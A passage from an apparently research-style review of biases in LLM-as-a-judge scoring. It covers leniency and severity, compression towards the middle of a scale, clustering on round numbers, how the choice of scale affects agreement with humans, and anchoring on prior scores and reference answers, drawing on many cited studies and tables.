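AI graders can also give scores that are too low. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had GPT-4.1 read about 10,000 survey comments from people who had attended Major League Baseball games in spring 2025. The fans had rated their day from 0 to 10 and then explained the rating. GPT-4.1 saw only the explanation and had to predict the rating. Its predictions ranked the fans well, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but were 0.96 points too low on average.

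| Fan's own rating | Responses | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 714 | +1.20 |
| 3–6 | 1,736 | −1.23 |
| 7–8 | 3,027 | −1.64 |
| 9–10 | 4,951 | −0.76 |

The predictions fell short of the fans' ratings by less at 9–10 than at 3–6, so over that part of the scale the predictions rose faster than the ratings. Hong and colleagues describe the predictions as compressed, but this doesn't fit the whole table, because compression would make the shortfall largest at the top. The predictions were too high only at the very bottom, where there is little room for an error in the other direction.

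Their explanation is that the comment and the rating measure different things. One fan gave the day a 10, wrote that everything was great, and complained about paying $40 to park. GPT-4.1 predicted a 5. People write about what stood out, often a complaint, while the rating also covers the pleasant parts of the day and their affection for the team. The average errors support this explanation. They were −0.55 when the model reported high confidence, mostly on comments with a clear overall verdict, and −1.56 when it reported medium confidence.

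Hong and colleagues work for Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of text analysis, so they have an interest in treating the gap as useful information rather than a mistake. They acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may give negative words too much weight. Either way, the model was predicting the fans' scores rather than grading, so the result shows that it underestimated their generosity, not that it has high standards of its own.

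Medical scoring provides a more direct test. In the clock-drawing test, which helps doctors screen for cognitive impairment, patients draw a clock face showing ten past eleven. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four models score 597 of these drawings from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), with about 100 drawings at each level. GPT-5's errors tended towards the middle of the scale. It gave a 1 to nearly 60% of the drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5.

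Drawings at the ends of a scale can only be misjudged inwards, so any imperfect grader would pull some scores towards the centre. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on scored drawings. GPT-5 made errors towards the centre on 34.0% of drawings, compared with 25.6% for the trained model, but its slope was only 0.049 lower. GPT-5's extra pull towards the centre was modest and mattered mostly at the ends of the scale.

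The other models also graded severely. The researchers treated a score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment. Among drawings that deserved a 4 or a 5, GPT-5.4 scored 55% at 3 or lower, Claude 4 Sonnet 69%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72% and GPT-5 19%. Leniency would have raised these scores. Compression alone is also an unlikely explanation, since GPT-5.4, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored at most 4% of the weaker drawings above 3.

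Machine marks show a similar pull towards the centre when compared with teachers' marks. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites research by Wetzler and colleagues on undergraduate psychology essays, in which machine marks were more lenient than instructors' marks for weak essays and harsher for strong ones. A slope below 1, with a crossover somewhere in the middle of the range, predicts this pattern. A class of mostly strong students would conclude that the machine was harsh.

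### What depends on the model and the task

Models can differ widely in how high they score the same essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 LLM judges on 2,377 essays from two collections, one of them from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. On the ENEM essays, the most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, although all the judges' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Scores also shifted between older and newer versions of a model in all five comparisons, by as much as 133 points.

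A single model can also go from generous to severe when the task changes. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's advice led to inflated ratings. But when they tried the model in AI Scientist, an automated research system with its own reviewing step, it tended to reject every paper, and they had to replace it. In that system, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 85.4% of papers and GPT-4.1-nano accepted 17.1%, compared with the conference's own acceptance rate of 31.7%.

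Leniency is therefore common but not universal. It appears in many paper reviews, in relevance labels and in ratings of people without measured results, but the size and direction of the bias depend on the model, the version, the prompt and the quality of the items. Avoidance of extreme scores, especially the lowest, is more widespread. Exceptions include GPT-5's paper reviews, which followed the human distribution closely, and GPT-4.1's baseball predictions. No standard deduction would suit all of these graders, because taking off a point would improve Qwen's average in the paper reviews but double GPT-4.1's error on the baseball survey.

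## Favoured numbers and the choice of scale

A grader's scores can also cluster on a few favoured numbers, which some papers call heaping or numerical bias. Clustering differs from inflation and can occur at any average score. A grader that gives only 3s and 7s may still have exactly the right average, while one that adds 1.3 points to every correct score inflates them all without clustering. Clustering also differs from compression, because the favoured numbers can span the whole scale, as when a grader gives only 1s and 10s.

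Models differ in where their scores cluster. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several models score attempted solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The Qwen models' scores clustered near 10, while those of GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open models from OpenAI, spread across much of the scale. In the clock-drawing test that Zhang and colleagues ran, GPT-5 erred towards the middle of the scale.

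One way to measure clustering is the effective number of scores, 1 / Σp², where p is the share of items that receive each score. A grader that uses ten scores equally often has an effective number of 10. A grader that splits its items evenly between 3 and 7 has an effective number of 2. If it instead gives 80% of them a 7 and the rest a 3, the effective number drops to about 1.5.

Some clustering accurately reflects the quality of the answers. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three instructors marked 1,200 exam answers that required students to write computer commands. On average they gave full marks to 557 answers and zero to 350, about three-quarters of the total, because a command mostly either works or doesn't. GPT 5.2 gave full marks or zero to only 36% of the answers without the instructors' rubric, and to about half with it. Its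 scores therefore clustered too little at the two ends, because it gave partial credit to answers that the instructors gave full marks or zero.

### Round numbers on a scale of 1 to 100

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, collected 64,000 scores from two 2023 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which rated summaries on a scale of 1 to 100. The summaries came from SummEval, which contains 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. Experts had already rated every summary for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

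The models mostly gave scores between 70 and 100 and rarely gave any below 60. Scores of 90 and 95 were far more common than neighbours such as 92, and scores also clustered at 60, 70, 75, 80 and 85. Stureborg and colleagues point out that academic marking often neglects the range from 1 to 60 too.

It is very unlikely that far more summaries deserve a 90 than a 92, so a researcher can spot this kind of clustering without any reference scores. Inflation can't be identified this way, because the summaries might be good enough to deserve scores in the high range.

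Rounding hides some differences and exaggerates others. If a grader rounds to the nearest five, summaries worth 88 and 92 both get 90, but summaries worth 92 and 93 get 90 and 95. Different scores may not reflect different quality. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a result from ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of questions about meetings, in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores fell into only three groups: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. Humans gave about the same scores to answers GPT-4 rated 6 as to answers it rated 10.

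Newer models still often give round numbers. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, between 89% and 100% of the percentages in the portfolios that models recommended were multiples of five, compared with 20% if all whole numbers were equally likely. Requiring a web search first lowered the share to between 63% and 69% for models in the GPT-5.4 family, but only from 100% to 96% for GPT-4o. Portfolio percentages are not grades, and rounding them is a sensible convention, but the drop suggests that rounding depends partly on how much specific information a model has.

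Models don't favour round numbers in every task. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) studied which number a model gives when it can choose freely from a range. Base models did not avoid round numbers, but post-trained models did, and they avoided multiples of 10 more than other multiples of 5. So the round scores probably reflect something about rating or estimating, such as the way people write down marks, rather than a general preference for numbers that end in 0 or 5. The difference between tasks also matters for methods that estimate a grader's favoured numbers by asking it for random ones, as *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) does.

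### Does a finer scale rank items better?

Stureborg and colleagues wanted more levels because a five-point scale produces many ties. To see whether finer scales helped, they compared GPT-4's scores with the experts' using Kendall's τ, a measure of rank agreement. In its simplest form:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A tied pair adds nothing to the top of the fraction, so ties push τ towards 0. With no ties, a τ of 0.428 would mean that GPT-4 and the experts ordered about 71% of pairs the same way. The table gives the average τ over the four qualities. For the single scores, GPT-4 always wrote its most likely answer. For the last column, the researchers drew ten answers at random and averaged them.

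| Scale | Possible single scores | τ, single score | τ, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5 in thirds (1, 1.33, 1.67 …) | 13 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

Going from five levels to ten helped considerably, but going to a hundred lost about half of that gain. The grader left much of the longer scale unused, and its clustering on 90 and 95 wasted part of the rest. For coherence, however, 1 to 100 did slightly better than 1 to 10 (0.463 against 0.450), while for relevance it did far worse (0.339 against 0.462). Averaging ten answers improved only the coarsest scale, where it broke ties. On the finer scales, the randomness of the draws seems to have outweighed the benefit of the extra levels.

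These correlations are all modest and come from a June 2023 model tested on one kind of text. The researchers advised using a scale of 1 to 10. They also advised scoring only one quality per prompt, because an earlier score shifted later ones towards it.

### Agreement on the number itself

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how closely models' scores matched people's. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, waiting about a week or more before scoring the same material on another scale. Six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-7B) did the same task without a reasoning step. Both students and models could give fractional scores, such as 3.7.

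The measure was the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It treats the variation in a table of scores as the sum of three parts and takes the share that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover error)

If one rater gives everything two extra points, the variance between raters grows and the ICC falls, although the ranking stays the same. Erratic scoring adds to the leftover error and lowers it too. With n items and k raters, researchers estimate the ICC of a single rater as:

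ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

Here MS_I is k times the variance of the items' average scores, MS_R is n times the variance of the raters' average scores, and MS_E is the variance that remains after removing both. A value of 1 means the raters give identical scores. By a common guideline, values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent.

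Grader X, the invented grader that ranked five answers perfectly but scored them too high, shows the difference from a rank correlation. The reference scores were 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and Grader X gave 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. These produce MS_I = 7.85, MS_R = 25.6 and MS_E = 0.35, so:

ICC = 7.5 / (7.85 + 0.35 + 0.4 × 25.25) = 7.5 / 18.3 = 0.41

Subtracting 3.2 from each of its scores would raise the ICC to 0.93. Grader Y, which gave only 8s and 9s, has an ICC of just 0.12 despite its high rank correlation.

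Another version of the ICC measures consistency. It leaves out the variance between raters and would give Grader X 0.91. The bash exam study used this version to compare models with instructors, on the grounds that a constant offset is easy to subtract. Two papers that report "the ICC" may therefore have measured different things. Li and colleagues used the stricter version, absolute agreement, and compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

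| Scale | ICC, students and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0 to 5 scale came out best and 0 to 10 worst, the opposite of what the older study would lead one to expect. But the differences are small, and the order changes from one benchmark to another:

| Benchmark | What raters scored | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
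|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | Choices in moral dilemmas | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The overall figure of 0.853 overstates the models' performance on summaries, truthfulness and chatbot answers, which are closer to the work LLM judges usually do. But a low ICC does not always mean large errors. On the 0 to 5 scale, MT-Bench had the lowest ICC but also the smallest average gap, at 8.5% of the scale. If most answers are about equally good, scores vary little between items, so even small disagreements make up a large share of the total variance.

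Part of the weakness of the 0 to 10 scale may also come from the students. The six men agreed with one another less on that scale (ICC 0.836) than on the 0 to 5 scale (0.904), while the six women's agreement hardly changed. On the 0 to 10 scale, the men's agreement with the models was 0.751, down from 0.839 on the 0 to 5 scale, while the women's was 0.805, down from 0.831. If the men had used the 0 to 10 scale as consistently as the women did, its disadvantage might have been much smaller.

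The researchers also reran Llama and Gemini at four settings for the randomness of their answers. The 0 to 5 scale tended to have the highest agreement, leading in five of the eight runs and tying for first in a sixth. The 0 to 10 scale had the lowest agreement in five.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious reason is that one study measured rank order and the other measured agreement between the scores themselves. Five whole-number levels produce ties, which lower τ. Ties alone do not lower an ICC, but it falls if a longer scale makes a model's scores higher or lower overall than people's. A longer scale can therefore raise τ while lowering the ICC.

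The "1 to 5" and "0 to 5" scales also differed in how many scores were available. GPT-4 had to give a whole number on the plain five-point scale, whereas the newer study let every rater use fractions. The older study's scale in thirds is a closer match, and it reached a τ of 0.413, nearly as good as the 0.428 for 1 to 10. This suggests that coarse steps, rather than the upper limit of 5, limited the performance of the five-point scale in 2024.

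The two studies also used human scores differently. Stureborg and colleagues compared every scale with one fixed set of expert ratings, so only GPT-4's scores changed. Li and colleagues had people score everything again on each scale, so their agreement figures reflect changes in both the human and the model scores. The choice of task explains less of the difference, since both studies used SummEval and Li and colleagues still found much better agreement there on 0 to 5 than on 0 to 10, although with only 25 summaries. The models also differed, and Li and colleagues averaged six of them, which smooths out some of each model's clustering.

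For ranking items by a single whole-number score, there is reason to prefer about ten levels to five, but the older study gives no reason to use a hundred. If the number itself matters, perhaps because of a cut-off, a 0 to 5 scale that allows fractions is a reasonable starting point, but it should be checked on the task at hand. Neither study identifies one best scale for graders in general.

### Why 4 out of 5 need not become 80 out of 100

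People usually convert a score by keeping its relative position on the scale:

position = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

On a 0 to 5 scale, a 4 is 80% of the way up and becomes 8 out of 10 or 80 out of 100. If the scale starts at 1, a 4 is only 75% of the way up. A whole-number 4 also stands for anything from 3.5 to 4.5. Converted from a 1 to 5 scale to a 1 to 10 scale, that range runs from 6.6 to 8.9, so a grader could fairly give the same item a 7, an 8 or a 9.

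Suppose a grader consistently places an item 71% of the way up any scale. On a scale of 1 to 5 that is 3.84, which it rounds to 4. On 1 to 10 it is 7.39, so it gives a 7. On 1 to 100 it is about 71, and if the grader favours round numbers it gives a 70. Converted back to percentages, the same opinion becomes 75%, 67% and 70% of the way up.

Real graders show larger effects. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested 13 scales and 17 models while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The prompt gave the lowest and highest score but did not describe what any number meant. In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini scored its own answers, and the researchers converted its scores to 0–100 with the formula above. These are some of the averages:

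| Scale in the prompt | MATH-500 (mathematics) | Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | WritingBench (writing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | 89.9 |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 84.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 85.9 |
| −5 to 5 | 87.2 | 97.6 | 91.4 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 79.9 |

On WritingBench, the same texts averaged about 4.5 out of 5 but 8.45 out of 10, where direct conversion would give 9. Rounding near the top of the scale may explain some of the gap. An answer worth 92% of the maximum rounds up to 5 out of 5 but down to 9 out of 10, and these errors don't cancel out when most answers are good. Mathematics scores moved much less, probably because a clear solution leaves less room for judgement.

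Clustering is clearest on the study's unusual scales. When GPT-5-mini scored from 6 to 7, it gave 7.0 to 77.9% of answers, which converts to 100 on a 0-to-100 scale. When it scored from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was still 7.0, given to 58.5% of answers, but that converts to only 80. Awkward limits did not always draw scores to a round number, however. On a scale from 0.74 to 15.74, the most common score was the maximum, 15.74.

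The language of the prompt also affected how often the model gave the maximum score. On the scale of 0.74 to 1.48, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 33.9% of English answers when the prompt was in English, 14.3% when it was in Chinese and 38.7% when it was in Japanese.

When GPT-5-mini scored answers from eight models on six of the scales, the models ranked in the same order on every scale, both on MATH-500 and on Arena-Hard. These rankings were less sensitive to the scale than individual scores were, because they rest on averages over 500 answers per model and many of the gaps between the models were wide. Compared with the 0 to 5 scale, the other twelve scales changed 14.2% of individual scores by more than 10 points out of 100.

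To compare scores from two scales, a team can have the grader score a sample of items on both and then match the results. This gives a conversion for that particular grader, prompt and kind of text, which the formula does not.

### Newer and reasoning models

More capable models are usually less sensitive to the scale. Kim and colleagues compared scores on a 0 to 5 scale with scores on a 0.74 to 1.48 scale for answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Changing the scale moved more than 90% of the scores from two Llama 3.1 models by over 10 points, compared with 22.7% of GPT-5-mini's scores, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's and 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's. Larger models within a family are not always less sensitive, since Qwen3-8B was steadier than Qwen3-32B.

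In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and their ratings served as the reference. The researchers tried four scales with the models and converted all the scores to 1–7.

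| Scale | Average size of the bias | Average error per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 0 to 1, with two decimals | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

The finer scales came slightly closer to the human ratings, but they had a built-in advantage. The human reference is an average, such as 4.3, which a model limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 can't match exactly. If the averages were spread evenly, rounding alone would put even a perfect grader off by 0.25 on average on that scale. The small gap between 0.51 and 0.43 is therefore weak evidence that these models judge better on a fine scale.

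The −3 to 3 scale caused a more serious problem. It has as many levels as 1 to 7 and worked about as well for sentiment, but it made toxicity ratings 0.31 points too high on average. A harmless sentence should get −3, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models treated 0 as "neutral", which makes sense for sentiment but not for toxicity. Longer prompts that explained the scores reduced the error.

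*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that three-point scales had the lowest correlations with human ratings of sentiment, although these were still 0.87 to 0.90. A coarse scale can also make graders look more consistent with one another. In *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on chatbots' use of stored memories, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4-Fast scored 30 samples on scales of five to ten points. All three gave the same score to 40% of the samples on the five-point scale and to 13% on the ten-point scale. Identical scores are more likely when there are fewer options, so the spread of the scores relative to the length of the scale is a fairer test. That spread was 0.073 for five points and 0.088 for ten, a much smaller difference than in the share of identical scores.

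The best model can also depend on the scale. When rating sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three models closest to people on the seven-point scales, but ranked between eighth and tenth out of ten on the 0 to 100 scale. A model chosen for its results on one scale may therefore be the wrong choice for another.

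## How numbers in the prompt pull the score

Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already seen pulls the next number they give toward it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

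AI graders also score with other numbers in their context. The prompt may contain the limits of the scale, a scored example or a score from an earlier round, and the grader may already have written other scores in the same answer.

### When an earlier number is evidence

An earlier score for a text, unlike a spin of the wheel, can be real evidence of quality. Suppose a grader would give an essay 8 on its own reading but also sees that another grader gave it 6. If the two make independent errors that average to zero, the best estimate is:

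estimate = (1 − w) × own score + w × earlier score

The weight w on the other grader's score is the variance of the grader's own errors divided by the sum of both graders' error variances. If the two graders are equally reliable, w is 0.5 and the best estimate is 7, halfway between 8 and 6. If the 6 came from a wheel of fortune, w is practically zero and the grader should stay at 8. Anchoring is any movement toward the 6 beyond what w justifies.

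Even a justified adjustment can mislead a user who wanted a second opinion. If the user averages the earlier 6 with a 7 that was adjusted down from 8, the first grader's opinion gets three-quarters of the weight in the resulting 6.5.

Other numbers are meant to change the score. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of bias in LLM judges, gives the judge a high-quality reference answer and reserves 7 to 8 points out of 10 for answers of similar quality, an instruction the grader ought to follow. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) added one scored example to the prompt before GPT-5.4 scored four answers to a different question. GPT-5.4 picked the best answer 71.7% of the time with no example, 72.4% with a good one and 73.8% with a bad one. These gains are small relative to the margin of error of about two points, and they disappeared when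 the researchers averaged eight scores per answer.

A fair test of anchoring needs a number that carries no information, and a matching prompt without that number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 factual questions with nine numeric options. The sentence contained a low number, a high number, or a string of Xs of the same length in tokens. The table shows how far the number moved the model's average answer, as a share of the range of options.

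| Model | Low number | High number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | −0.112 | +0.134 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | −0.035 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 |

If the options ran from 15 to 49 days, a shift of 0.202 would be about seven days. Every number moved answers toward itself, even in the base models, so anchoring does not depend on post-training. However, these are small models answering factual questions, and a stray number may have less effect when a model is grading a text it can see in full.

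### Scores given earlier in the same answer

Asking for several scores in one answer is cheaper than requesting each separately. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single answer. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight line could predict 96% of the variation in one score from the other for GPT-4, and 10% for the experts. GPT-4's consistency score therefore added almost no information beyond its coherence score.

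The correlation doesn't prove that the first number pulled the second. GPT-4 might have based both scores on one overall judgment of the summary. Also, the experts gave most summaries a 4 or a 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to produce low correlations.

Moving a quality to a different place in the list is a more direct test. When GPT-3.5 Turbo scored coherence first, its agreement with the experts (Kendall's τ) was 0.400. When it scored coherence second, third and fourth, the agreement was 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368. Later scores were somewhat worse, but the drop was much smaller than one might expect from the correlation of 0.979.

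In the study of 12 essay judges, Sunkavalli measured the halo effect, in which an overall impression spreads into scores for separate qualities. Good writers tend to do well on everything, so he measured the correlation between scores that remained after accounting for each essay's general quality and each judge's severity. For six cheaper models, scoring each quality in a separate request cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. This is good evidence that giving the scores in one answer makes them more correlated, either because earlier digits influence later ones or because a shared impression influences them all.

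Human raters show a halo effect too. On two sets of English essays, none of the models showed a stronger halo than the more halo-prone of the two trained raters, so the large gap between GPT-4 and the experts on news summaries may not hold for other models and tasks. Separate requests are still a sensible precaution, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them as its main method.

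### A previous score supplied as context

Software that revises a text until it passes often keeps the last score in the prompt. To see what this does, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 had written the texts to be "competent but not exceptional". There were three versions of the prompt:

- The plain version contained the task, the text and the rubric.
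- The revision version added a note that the text was a revision.
- The prior-score version added the note, an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 up to 3.99.

Each model scored every text 100 times with each version at four randomness settings. Of the 192,000 attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the prior-score version with the plain one. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical standard deviation of the scores.

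| Model | Change in score | 95% interval | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
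| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The intervals for all eight models except Llama-3.1-8B lie below zero. Those for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B are only just below it, so five models showed a drop large enough to matter much. Claude's scores fell the most, but Llama-3.2-3B has the largest d because its scores vary so little. The drop was much smaller for code reviews (0.05 points on average) than for creative writing, factual answers and summaries (0.28 to 0.34).

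It is less clear that the previous score itself caused the drop. The prior-score version also added an attempt number, and every previous score was a fail. The prompt didn't tell the models that the scores were random, so some caution about a text that had apparently just failed could be reasonable. Because no previous score was above 3.99, the experiment can't show whether a high one would raise scores.

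If a grader anchors on the previous score in its prompt, a 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does. The previous score made no difference for one piece of creative writing. GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.80 with the revision note and to 4.36 with the full block, and the probability that its score began with a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%, whichever previous score the prompt contained. This looks like a general penalty for texts with a history of failure. For one summary, the previous score did matter, which looks like anchoring. The reported slope implies an average of about 3.4 after a 1.0 and 4.2 after a 3.9, compared with 4.25 for the plain prompt.

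A second experiment used labels instead of scores, on messages that a company checks for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 judged 219 messages with and without a wrong label presented as the result of an earlier check. The researchers picked this label at random from the two wrong options. Accuracy fell from 76.3% without the label to 68.5% with it. Of the 167 messages GPT-4.1 labelled correctly without the earlier label, it switched 17 to the wrong label in the prompt. These switches are stronger evidence of anchoring, because a general loss of confidence would not favour that particular label as much.

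Telling the model to disregard the earlier result brought the estimated loss of accuracy to zero with the messages, but was less effective with the summary. There, GPT-4.1's score still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning, though the size of the previous score no longer mattered. Asking the model to reason through each criterion first increased the drop to 0.63 points.

Newer reasoning models also anchor on numbers in the prompt. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on management decisions designed to reveal six human biases. Anchoring was the only bias that appeared in the human direction, and it was strong (d = 1.89). Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias, but the test covered a narrow range of reasoning lengths for some models. For example, GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens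 whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Asking the models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five relevant decisions, though five are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.057).

### Numbers in the instructions

A grader's instructions contain numbers even when nobody has scored the text before. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying the effect of such numbers after they added an example of a four-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant and the scores of other, unrelated answers shifted.

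Five models scored 5,421 answers from four benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 5. The standard prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. Other versions listed the descriptions from 5 to 1 or in random order, replaced the digits with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v), or added a reference answer with a score attached.

They measured stability in two ways, both of which compare each answer's new score with its score under the standard prompt. The flip rate is the share of scores that change, and the mean absolute deviation is the average size of the change, counting unchanged scores as zero. They also measured correlation with human scores on two of the benchmarks and with GPT-4.1's scores on the other two. The table gives flip rates for the largest benchmark, BiGGen Bench, which has 2,780 answers.

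| Model | From 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

Most flips were small. Reversing the order gave GPT-4o a mean absolute deviation of 0.29, so the scores that changed moved by about 1.2 points on average. The flips also didn't necessarily make the scores worse. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on this benchmark was 0.567 under the standard prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the different orders and labels. Some of the flips would probably have happened with any change to the wording, because many answers fall near the border between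 two scores.

Reference answers introduce a number for the score to move towards, unlike changes to the order or the labels, which show that the layout of the instructions matters. When the score attached to a reference was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the new answer a similar score. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had written these weaker references to fit the descriptions of their scores, so a reference scored 2 was a genuine example of a two-point answer. It was useful information about the scale, but not a reason to give a different answer a 2.

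A reference answer with full marks caused the most flips for four of the five models in the table, but it also gave some of the best agreement with people. Such a reference shows the judge what a correct answer looks like, so many of those flips were probably corrections. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend using one rather than a reference with a lower score.

This seems to conflict with Lail and Markham's results, in which a bad example helped slightly more than a good one. But they only checked which of four answers scored highest. An example that lowered all four scores by a point would not change which answer won, so their test could miss a large shift in the scores overall.

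### How far the likeness to herding goes

Like herding among reviewers, anchoring in graders makes later scores partly repeat earlier ones instead of adding independent information. Hiding the earlier score works better for a model than for a human reviewer because the model starts each new prompt with no memory of the last.

Earlier scores can influence human reviewers and models for different reasons. A reviewer may trust the crowd, want to fit in or not look at the other ratings at all. A model processes a previous score as more tokens in the context, in the same way as the words of the essay, so the score may or may not affect the result. On one test text, Llama-3.3-70B gave the digit 4 a probability of almost 100% with or without a previous score in the prompt. Owusu and colleagues also found that low and high anchors acted through nearly the same layers of a model, which suggests a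 general mechanism for using numbers in context.

A grader can also follow its own earlier verdicts. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Before the test item, the conversation contained 5 to 50 verdicts on other items, 90% of them the same. These verdicts changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by more when the model had been unsure about the item.

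Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, so the pull did not build up over a long conversation. Negative histories had about 1.5 times the effect of positive ones, whereas early up-votes had the stronger effect in the herding experiment on a social news site. A general drift towards "no" may explain part of this difference, since even a balanced history moved the models that way.

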